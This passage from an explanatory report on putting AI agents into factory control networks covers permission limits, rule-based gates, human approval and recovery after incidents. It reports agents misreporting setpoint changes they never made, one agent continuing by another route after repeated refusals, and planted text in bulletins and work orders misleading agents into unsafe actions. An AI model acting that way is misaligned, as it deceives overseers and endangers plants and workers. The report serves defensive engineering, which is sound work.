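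Dragos also reports that 73 percent of all the incidents it has responded to involved compromised logins for jump hosts or virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that remote staff use. A briefing for manufacturers, Dragos (2026), describes the same 73 percent slightly differently, as cases in which attackers either exploited these systems or reused credentials. Under either description, intruders often get in through the systems set up for legitimate remote access. A plant that routes all its remote access through one jump host has only one remote entry point to monitor, but a stolen login for that host may be more useful to an intruder than any other login in the plant.

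*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the previous 12 months, 32 percent of respondents had introduced or significantly expanded segmentation or zero trust in their OT networks. This figure covers only recent changes, so it doesn't show how many networks were already well divided or how many are now.

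More worryingly, 31 percent had no formal central inventory of their remote access points, or no inventory at all. A plant can't restrict a conduit that its engineers don't know about. External access also played a part in half of the reported incidents, but only 22 percent of respondents reported an incident, so that half is about 36 organisations if everyone answered the question.

Dragos and OPSWAT sponsored the survey (Dragos, 2025; *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*), and both sell products for the problems it describes. Manufacturing was not among the four largest groups of respondents, which included energy, information technology and government, so the survey is a rough guide to factories at best. The Dragos assessments have an advantage because specialists examined the networks, while the survey relies on what respondents knew about their own.

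### Old machines, suppliers and cloud products

In the SANS survey, 60 percent of respondents said they hadn't fully secured remote access because they lacked the time, budget or staff, and 46 percent said their old systems didn't work with the controls. Besides buying equipment, a plant may lose production while engineers rewire a line's network. At the $300 to $500 a minute that a stopped line costs GE Appliances, a four-hour stop would cost $72,000 to $120,000. Plants can avoid most of this loss by waiting for a planned shutdown, but they may have only one a year.

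Old equipment makes even the first step risky. CISA warns in its April guide that a routine network scan can knock an old device offline. NIST accepts that replacing everything is sometimes neither economically nor technically feasible. The NCSC advises plants to treat obsolete products as untrusted and isolate them, but only as a temporary measure with a date for replacement. It also counts up-to-date software as obsolete if it depends on an obsolete operating system, so a new AI connector installed on a SCADA server with an unsupported version of Windows would count as obsolete.

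Suppliers often need remote access to repair their machines, and some get much more than they need. The NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to a flat network to service one machine and can reach every other device on the network. It recommends one shared, well-protected entrance in the buffer network instead of a separate VPN for each supplier. The plant can open that entrance for an agreed maintenance window and close it afterwards. Somebody then has to be available to approve a repair session at 3 a.m., and existing contracts may not require the supplier to cooperate. A factory whose only link is a one-way gateway can't have remote repairs, so it has to wait for a technician to visit and pay for the trip.

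Products that depend on the cloud are the hardest to fit into a divided network. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on their own premises or without a continuous connection, and to secure the right to switch off its AI features. Many security software products now also rely on the supplier's servers. A plant can put a server in the buffer network to download updates for these products and pass them on.

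That solution doesn't work for an agent whose model runs in the cloud, because the model has to answer a request at every step. The plant could keep the agent in the buffer network and allow it one outbound connection to the model provider. Or it could run a language model on site. Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions tells Food Engineering that fully contained models will be available for this. An on-site model keeps plant data in the building and needs no internet connection, but it may be smaller and weaker. In *NetInjectBench*, models small enough to run on a single computer chose an unsafe action in most of the attacks, so moving an agent off the internet may make it easier to mislead through a work order.

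## Limiting what an agent may do

A firewall that lets an agent send setpoints to a controller lets through harmful values as well as useful ones. A plant can limit what the agent's login allows, have a program check each request before it reaches the controller, and ask a person to approve the important ones. These controls fail in different ways, so a plant that lets an agent control equipment needs more than one of them.

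### Permissions, identity and expiry

The safest way to start is to let an agent read only the records its task needs and write nothing. If engineers later want the syrup pump's maintenance agent to draft work orders, they can add that one permission without changing the others.

The agent also needs its own login instead of a shared control-room account. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log an AI system's activity under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

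With just-in-time credentials, the plant issues a login when an approved job starts, and the login expires when the job ends. If an agent needs to change a setpoint for two hours a week, a stolen login works for at most two of the week's 168 hours, while a stolen permanent password works for all of them. Expiry doesn't protect against planted text that misleads the agent during those two hours, because the login is still valid then.

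*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, recommends all of these measures. Agencies from five countries wrote the guidance together, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance also advises organisations to check permissions at every request, because an intruder can exploit an approval that was correct only when the agent started. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs.

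The guidance suggests dividing work between agents with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader handles outside text but can't change anything, while the actuator can make changes but never receives the text. The protection depends heavily on what the reader can pass to the actuator. Suppose an oven maker's bulletin recommends a hotter setting for a new flour. If the reader writes a prose summary, it may include a sentence planted in the bulletin, such as "the shift manager has approved this". If the reader can only fill in a form with an equipment number, a setting and a value, the form has no field for that sentence.

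A misled reader can still enter the wrong value in the form. The plant therefore needs a check on the value that doesn't depend on a language model.

### A fixed-rule gate for an oven

A gate is ordinary software that checks each of the agent's requests against rules written by the plant's engineers, then accepts or refuses it. The rules don't take into account any explanation the agent gives. Only the gate has a login for the controller, so the agent can't send commands to the controller directly.

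Suppose a biscuit oven runs at 200 °C. A moisture meter at the exit shows the biscuits are too damp, and an agent asks to raise the setpoint to 210 °C.

| Check | Rule for this agent | Request for 210 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Oven 2's setpoint only | Pass |
| Operating state | Oven in production, exhaust fan running, no maintenance under way, no operator change in the past 30 minutes | Pass |
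| Permitted range | 190 to 220 °C | Pass |
| Rate of change | At most 5 °C a step, 15 minutes between steps, 15 °C a shift | Refuse: the step is 10 °C |
| Approved work order | Oven, value and time match an open order | Not reached |

The gate returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent requests 205 °C instead. This request passes the first four checks. The gate then looks up the work order, in which a supervisor has approved up to 210 °C on oven 2 between 14:00 and 18:00. It is 14:20, so the gate writes 205 to the controller, reads the value back to confirm it, and records the request. Fifteen minutes later the agent can request 210 °C, but the gate will reject the request if the exhaust fan has stopped.

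The gate has to get the operating state from the plant itself. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small language models on 15 commands that were safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, setting a machine to 100 revolutions a minute was safe only while nobody was interrupting the light beam that guards it. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when they had the safety rules. With the state, the best model judged both cases correctly for 13 of the 15 commands and the worst for none. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, which was inevitable because the same rules defined the correct answers. Still, the result shows that a language model is an unnecessary risk for this job.

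*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested such a gate on a real air-handling plant in South Korea, of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The gate checked the setpoint's name and range, whether a person had recently changed it, and the size and pace of changes. In 14 live runs, the gate blocked 25 of the 61 commands from language-model agents. Fifteen of those named a setpoint the agent had no permission to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity to its target in 12 runs.

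The refusal rate would probably be lower in normal use, because Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or its limits. More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported changes they had never made. In one, an agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five setpoint changes. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. Staff should therefore rely on the gate's record and treat the agent's account as unconfirmed.

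An agent may keep trying after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described refusing an agent several times and watching it continue by another approach. In a factory, the agent might try to heat the same oven by changing a different setpoint. Joo and Kim ended a run after five refusals in a row, which is a sensible rule for a plant to copy.

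### A harmful request within every limit

Now suppose the moisture meter has drifted and the biscuits were never damp. The agent makes the same request, and the supervisor sees the same false reading and approves the same work order. Both 5 °C steps pass all five checks, and the oven scorches the rest of the shift's biscuits. The safety system does not trip, because 210 °C is a safe temperature for the oven.

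*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) reports the same limitation with an agent that runs a real machine for coating X-ray mirrors. The machine's interlocks apply equally to the agent and to the operator's panel, but the safety layer has no model of the coating process. A bad recipe can therefore spoil the mirror even when the safety layer protects the machine, so the researchers judge the finished coating separately.

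Requests that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. The oven might tolerate 220 °C or the slowest belt speed, but biscuits baked at the highest temperature for the longest time could catch fire. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office version. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. The researchers built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. When the monitor could block actions, harmful outcomes fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent.

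For the oven, engineers could make the highest permitted temperature depend on the belt speed. They could also have the gate simulate each request before accepting it. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested this on a simulated distillation column, where an agent proposed new setpoints every five minutes. The gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and refused any proposal that would break one of nine limits. At one operating point where the agent tended to abandon the product specification, the gate cut the worst accumulated error from about 11.5 to 0.8.

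The simulation also blocked useful work. Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 occurred where the product specification was exactly at a safety limit, which made a previously good operating point unusable. A bakery would have the same problem if a recipe called for 220 °C and the gate's limit was also 220 °C. A simulation also cannot detect drift in a moisture meter if it takes its starting values from that meter.

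### Matching actions to change records

The gate's work-order check handles false claims of approval. Shayoni and colleagues tested a similar check against the planted texts in *NetInjectBench*. Their gate allowed a change to a computer network only if a trusted record showed that somebody had approved that exact change, on that device, with that tool, for the current time. The agent could read a ticket that mentioned an approval, but the gate checked only the record.

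| | Unsafe actions in 240 attacks | Approved changes carried out, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 198 | 30 |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 12 | 0 |
| Gate that checks change records | 0 | 30 |

The ban covered only write operations, so it blocked every legitimate change but didn't prevent agents from revealing the network's layout in 12 cases. The gate let all the approved work through. In a separate test, it accepted 10 valid records and refused 90 variants with errors such as the wrong device or an expired time window.

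The zero in the table is partly true by definition, because none of the attacks came with a matching record and a correctly written gate had to block them. The benchmark also used small models, mock tools and tidy records. In a real plant, the gate would block some useful work. It would block a repair if a fault appeared at 2 a.m. and nobody was available to approve an order, or if a planner had typed oven 3 for a job on oven 2.

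The gate gives no protection if the agent can write the records that the gate checks. Many maintenance agents create work orders, so the plant has to keep approval in a field that only named people can change. An intruder with a supervisor's login could still approve a harmful order, and the gate would accept it.

### How often people approve bad requests

All of this depends on the person who approves the order. Three studies from 2026 measured how well people do this, though none took place in a factory. Hossain and colleagues used office tasks, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used everyday errands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with a coding agent.

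| Study | People | What they saw | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | The user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% |
| Yan | 34 | A prompt for every action | 40.3% |
| Yan | 35 | Prompts under rules they had set themselves | 66.8% |
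| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 86.4% |

The studies define "bad" differently. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, while some of Yan's requests only went beyond the task, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which some people may have welcomed. Anthropic's testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. A shift supervisor who is responsible for the oven might check a command more closely.

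Too many approval requests make people careless. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the coding agent's requests, though this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are safe. Some people stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The engineer in the simulated pump demonstration had also done this, by choosing "always accept".

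Too little information is a separate problem, because even an attentive person can't judge "change parameter 14 to 1" on its own. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding the restriction and the history cut unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 percent. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study had so few participants that the difference could be chance. Reviewers who saw the extra evidence also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8 percent, down from 91.7) and took about twice as long, a median of 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16.

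The level in the tank of cleaning solution rises 5 millimetres a second, so it would rise 19 centimetres while somebody read the full log. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI acts directly on controls, problems can escalate before operators know about them. Engineers should assign any response needed within seconds to an interlock or ordinary control logic, so that it doesn't depend on how quickly an agent or approver acts.

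Asking people to write rules in advance may not reduce the burden much. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that faced a prompt every time.

Approving a whole job may work better than approving each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that users read the plans. For the oven, a supervisor could approve one order for a rise to 210 °C, with the reason, the current recipe and a hand-held moisture reading attached. The gate would then enforce the two steps without asking again. The hand-held reading would also show that the meter is drifting, which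 the supervisor could not learn from the agent's request alone.

In the May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners call for human approval before high-impact actions and say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions qualify. An agent that made this decision itself could classify a harmful request as routine. The ACSC and its partners also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little protection if the agents share a model and read the same false record.

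### Testing before the agent reaches equipment

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test AI systems on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. The later tests should include hardware in the loop, which means real control hardware connected to a simulated process. A bakery could connect a spare PLC to a simulated oven, so that a bad setpoint wouldn't burn any real product. Virtual controllers are quicker to set up and are enough for tests that don't depend on physical effects, such as checking that the gate refuses an agent without a work order.

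Engineers can test the gate much more thoroughly than the agent. They can send it requests that name the wrong oven, arrive while a fan is stopped, ask for too large a step or cite an expired order. If the gate correctly refuses these requests today, it will still do so after the supplier changes the model. *APEXA* (2026) reports a test of this kind for motors at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The test ran 50 dangerous scenarios with each of four models, and fixed checks on position, speed and duration had no failures in the 200 trials. The motors were simulated, so the trials did not cover wear or jammed parts.

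The agent itself is harder to test, partly because language models may behave differently during evaluation, as the May guidance points out. The guidance recommends introducing agents in phases and withdrawing permissions after failures. The oven agent might spend its first two months only making recommendations, which engineers would compare with what the operators did and how the biscuits turned out. It could then get permission to make small changes to one oven. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation. Engineers have to test that return too, because an oven that loses its agent halfway through a change should hold a known temperature.

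### The case for acting faster

Manufacturers and their suppliers have good reasons to want software to act without approval, as the french-fry producer's refrigeration optimiser already does. If software proposed a change every five minutes, a person would have 288 to review each day. At 33 seconds each, that would take more than two and a half hours, and by the fiftieth the reviewer would probably be catching very few mistakes.

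Anthropic makes this argument for its coding agent, whose requests now go by default to an automated reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6 percent, but Anthropic sells the product and chose the test. An earlier version did worse on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission, a mistake that a separate change record prevents. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

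*Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (2026) describes a shift in research on factory agents in 2025 and 2026, from agents that plan work to agents that operate PLCs, although designers still prefer to keep a person involved.

Acting faster doesn't always improve control, however. In Rosenthal's simulation, when moving the column to a new target away from its normal conditions, the agent accumulated at most 36 percent as much error as a well-tuned conventional controller. When something disturbed a steady process, the agent's error was about ten times as large as the conventional controller's. These results come from one simulated column. A second model also handled disturbances poorly, but its runs didn't confirm the advantage in reaching new targets. Rosenthal recommends conventional control as the default and a gated agent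 only where the process needs a new plan.

Under the May guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A strict reading would probably rule out the oven agent. But the guidance is written mainly for office systems, and CISA and ASD's ACSC are slightly more permissive about plants, where they advise operators to "limit" active control by AI without a person involved.

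The need for speed is a good reason not to ask a person about every 5 °C step, but it is little reason to remove the gate, which can answer in a fraction of a second. It is also little reason to skip human approval when a decision is rare or hard to reverse. A bakery loses little by making an agent wait an hour for permission to change a recipe, and nothing by forbidding it to change the gate's own limits.

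## Disconnecting, running by hand and recovering

Suppose a bakery's oven agent reports five setpoint changes that the gate never recorded, and an engineer then finds a planted sentence in a bulletin the agent read last week. The staff have to stop the agent before they know whether it is faulty, misled or under an intruder's control, and they have to do so without starting a fire or spoiling more biscuits than stopping it saves.

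### The first hour

The gate is the best place to stop the agent's actions because every command to the oven passes through it. A supervisor sets the gate to refuse all the agent's requests. This takes seconds but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The oven keeps the last setpoint it received, and the agent's work orders stay on the technicians' lists, so the supervisor suspends those orders too.

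Next, the IT staff revoke the agent's access in case an intruder has a copy of its login. They cancel the login, replace the passwords stored in the agent's connectors and close any open sessions, which may otherwise continue after a password is cancelled.

If staff suspect an intruder, they cut the link between the office and plant networks. Pulling a cable is safer than changing a setting, because an intruder who controls the network equipment can change the setting back. In guidance written with international partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls separating networks through such settings "minimally effective" and accepts it only as an interim measure.

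The operators now need to check what the oven is really doing with instruments the agent could not have altered. They can use a hand-held thermometer, read the gas meter and look at the biscuits. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output with separate sensors and their own senses. If the readings agree with the screen, the operators can go on baking without the agent. If they disagree, it is safer to shut down in a written sequence, turning the burner off first and keeping the belt and exhaust fan running until the oven is empty. Stopping the belt first would leave biscuits to burn in a hot oven.

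If an oven is already overheating, the operator should turn off the burner before anyone looks for passwords. Someone should also copy the logs before resetting any equipment, because the heating plant in Poland lost its controllers' logs by resetting equipment first.

Not every suspicion justifies cutting every connection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a fictional electricity company that isolates itself in five steps:

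1. Stop remote workers from reaching the plant.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all connections between plant and other systems.
4. Cut the less important connections between plant networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what triggers each step. A bakery could do the same, so that a supervisor who sees an unexplained setpoint change at 2 a.m. doesn't have to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the agent.

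### When disconnecting causes the harm

A factory may come to depend on an agent without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a boiler supplies 10 tonnes of steam an hour to a syrup tank, a steriliser and a cleaning system, each of which draws 5 tonnes an hour while heating up. An agent staggers them so that no more than two heat at once. If the staff disconnect the agent, each PLC goes back to heating whenever its own temperature is low. Eventually all three heat at once, demand reaches 15 tonnes an hour, and the pressure drops. The steriliser cools mid-cycle, and the cans come out underheated. Every controller has worked correctly, and no safety system trips, because low pressure isn't dangerous to people.

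The remedy is for engineers to build a fallback before they connect the agent. In this case, a fixed timetable in the PLCs could give each machine its turn. It would waste some steam but would work with the cable unplugged. CISA and ASD's ACSC want plants' incident plans to include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

Cutting the office link can also disable equipment unrelated to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate lists services that plants often share with the office, including logins, network addresses, clocks, data storage and backups. If the operator screens check passwords on an office server, they may work normally for hours after the cut, until the next shift arrives and can't log in. The directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few can miss such a dependency.

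### Norsk Hydro in 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked computers across the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which had to disconnect almost everything. No AI agent was involved. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) traces the attack to an infected email attachment that an employee had opened three months earlier. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published the account on its website.

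The company shut down its office network and servers worldwide. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ransomware did not directly affect the control systems. Plants still had to work without the computers around those systems. Staff took manuals out of filing cabinets and worked with pen and paper, and retired employees who knew the old paper system came back to help. To keep arriving workers from connecting anything to the network, managers photographed handwritten warnings and texted them to the sites, where local shops printed them.

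Stopping everything would have been dangerous. A spokesman told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents and that sudden stoppages could cause emissions. PropertyCasualty360's *Norsk Hydro ransomware attack is severe but all too common* (2019) reported on the day that the potlines, which process molten aluminium and have to run around the clock, had switched to manual mode.

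Some of the company's businesses depended on office systems much more than others. A week after the attack, Norsk Hydro (2019) reported normal production in its energy, alumina, primary metal and rolling businesses, though primary metal and rolling needed more manual work. The business that presses aluminium into shaped profiles was at 70 to 80 percent. Its plants were completing individual customers' orders from paper, which may explain much of the gap, since a smelter can keep making metal without customers' order details.

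By 5 April most production was at or near normal, but billing and reporting still lagged, according to Claims Journal (2019). Operations overall were largely normal by the end of June, more than three months after the attack. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* puts the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner. In December 2019, Briggs put it lower, at close to $71 million.

### Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

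Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, fared much worse. After an attack it announced on 2 September 2025, it shut down all its global systems as a precaution, and production stopped. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, reports that the affected British sites usually made about 1,000 cars a day. Some office work continued by hand, but this could not keep the assembly lines running. Dealers registered cars manually, according to Autocar's *Police and cyber experts brought in as JLR remains crippled by hack*, and JLR set up a manual system to pay suppliers' outstanding invoices.

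JLR restored its first systems on 25 September, including invoicing and the centre that sends out spare parts, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Manufacturing restarted on 8 October, five weeks after the announcement. JLR began with engines, batteries, body panels and the logistics centre that feeds parts to its factories, then restarted the vehicle lines (JLR, 2025). Production was back to normal by 14 November, more than ten weeks after the announcement.

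JLR (2025) recorded £196 million in direct costs for the quarter to the end of September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body funded by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. The estimate covers more than 5,000 organisations and consists mostly of lost output at JLR and its suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the centre published the estimate on 22 October, before production had recovered, and warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected OT.

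Nothing in JLR's statements suggests that an AI agent at a plant was involved. JLR's factories stood still for five weeks because the company had switched off its own systems, regardless of what the intruders reached. Workers at a car plant need to know which parts to fit to which car and whether those parts have arrived. A manufacturer that uses an agent for scheduling and supplier messages depends on one more system that it may have to switch off, and it may no longer employ the people who used to do that work by telephone.

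### Guidance for running critical plants alone

Governments now ask operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for much longer isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set a target of keeping critical services running for three months while cut off from the internet and all other networks, and of being able to rebuild vital systems quickly. CISA followed in May 2026 with plans for isolation lasting "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to the plant network.

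The July 2026 guidance, the source of the five-step example, explains how to prepare for isolation but sets no fixed period. Operators first choose the minimum set of systems the service needs and agree how much they must supply to their most important customers. They then list every connection to those systems, build points where they can cut each one, and keep a secure paper copy of the plan. Firms with widely scattered sites may not be able to isolate each site physically, so the guidance advises them to encrypt the links they can't cut and prepare to rebuild quickly.

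Isolation also brings risks. Systems miss security updates, outside specialists can see less, and staff carry more files in on USB sticks. The computer that scans those sticks for malware may miss updates too. Staff have to keep checking that the isolation holds, because a forgotten route or a reconnected cable can undo it.

Most bakeries aren't critical infrastructure, and three months would be an expensive target for a biscuit line. JLR's five weeks is probably a better target for an ordinary manufacturer. The plan has to work without an agent over either period, because cutting the link makes a cloud model unavailable and an on-site model may be the reason the link was cut.

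### Restoring controllers, records and the agent

Recovery starts with the controllers because they act on the equipment directly. An engineer with a clean laptop reads the program and settings from each one and compares them with a trusted offline copy. For example, the oven's PLC might differ from its copy in 14 places. The engineer finds signed change orders for 11 of the differences and reverses the other three, one of which had raised an alarm limit. If the agent could create or approve change orders, the engineer also has to confirm them with the people who signed them.

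A recent backup may not be safe to restore. Intruders got into Norsk Hydro's systems about three months before they locked the computers, so a backup from the month before the lockout could have restored their access along with the data. Jeffries and colleagues advise keeping backups separate from the working systems, preferably offline, and rehearsing their use.

Staff should restore the maintenance records next. A backup is only a partial fix because it leaves out genuine work done since it was made. If the agent's login wrote 400 entries in the doubtful six weeks, staff should begin with those that closed a safety test, removed a bypass from the list or postponed an inspection. They should check each against evidence the agent couldn't write, such as a contractor's invoice, a part's serial number or the storeroom's paper slips. If nothing supports an entry, they should treat the job as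 not done. For the pump with the suspect bearing date, that might mean replacing one bearing unnecessarily if the date was true, but leaving the date in place could lead to a breakdown.

The last step is to clear false information from the agent's stored memory and documents. Otherwise, the agent could read an old summary that lists the pump as low-risk and write the false date back into the corrected history. It is safer to discard the memory than to edit it, and to rebuild the document store from checked originals. Deleting the poisoned bulletin from its folder may not be enough, because the agent's search index can hold a separate copy of the text. When the agent is reconnected, it should have a new login and, as when it was first installed, permission only to read and recommend.

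### Which batches can leave

Goods may still be unfit to sell after the machines are repaired. An opinion article in Eurasia Review makes this point about a factory where the screens show green and a truck is waiting, but nobody can trust the production records.

The quality team first has to decide how far back production is in doubt. Suppose the staff of a cannery discover an intrusion on Thursday afternoon, and the log shows the first unauthorised change on Wednesday night. If the intruder could edit the log, the team can't rely on that time. The last reliable evidence that the process was working properly might be a hand-held temperature check on Monday morning. The team would then hold everything made since that check, including cans in the warehouse, and warn customers who have already received some.

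It can then release batches one at a time. In this example, the steriliser should hold the cans at 121 °C, and a separate logger with its own sensor and memory travels through with them:

| Batch | Production database | Separate logger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 121 °C | 121 °C | Release once the quality manager has checked time and temperature |
| Wednesday | 121 °C | 116 °C | Hold for a food-safety specialist to decide on disposal |
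| Thursday | 121 °C | No reading | Hold, and destroy if no other sound evidence turns up |

The production database shows the same value for all three batches, so it can't separate the good one from the others.

Testing the finished cans is a weak substitute for the logger. If one can in 100 contained surviving bacteria, a laboratory that opened 100 cans at random would have about a 37 percent chance of finding no contaminated cans (0.99¹⁰⁰). The logger measures the heating that the whole batch depended on, though it could still miss a cold spot elsewhere in the steriliser. Scorched biscuits are much easier to detect, because an inspector can see them.

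Production managers have a strong motive to ship, so someone else should decide when to release goods. Eurasia Review suggests that buyers and suppliers agree beforehand which lots to quarantine, which records to preserve and who can approve release. It also proposes a joint exercise with a compromised operator screen and uncertain batch records, in which restarting the line doesn't count as success.

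### Practising without the agent

"Running by hand" can mean that the PLCs carry on while people do the agent's work, that planners replace the office systems with paper, or that operators turn valves themselves because the controllers have failed. Each needs different people and documents. If the plan is only "revert to manual", the night shift has to find out which of these is possible.

The number of operators on shift limits how many control loops a plant can run by hand. If 12 loops each need two minutes of attention every ten minutes, that makes 24 minutes of work in every ten, so the plant needs at least three operators. A night shift with one operator can run five loops at most. The plan should therefore list which five to keep running and how to shut down the rest. It should be on paper, stored with the wiring drawings, recipes, normal readings and suppliers' telephone numbers.

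CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, written with three other US agencies, tells operators to practise manual control and routinely test their backups and standby systems. Jeffries and colleagues want drills to include losing control of the equipment and losing sight of what it is doing. Losing sight of the equipment is harder to practise because operators have to leave working screens switched off and rely on gauges.

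Logging also has to be set up in advance. If the agent and human staff have separate identities, investigators can list everything the agent changed. Investigators also need a record of what the agent read, or they may never find the planted bulletin. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend recording both inputs and outputs.

Operators lose skills they don't use, and the agencies name this as a risk of relying heavily on AI. An operator who has approved an oven agent's suggestions for three years may never have corrected a damp batch by hand. The bakery could run one shift a month without the agent, accept a little more waste, and have experienced operators teach newer ones. Norsk Hydro had retired employees to call on who remembered the paper system. A factory that opens with agents already in place will have no such people unless it trains them.
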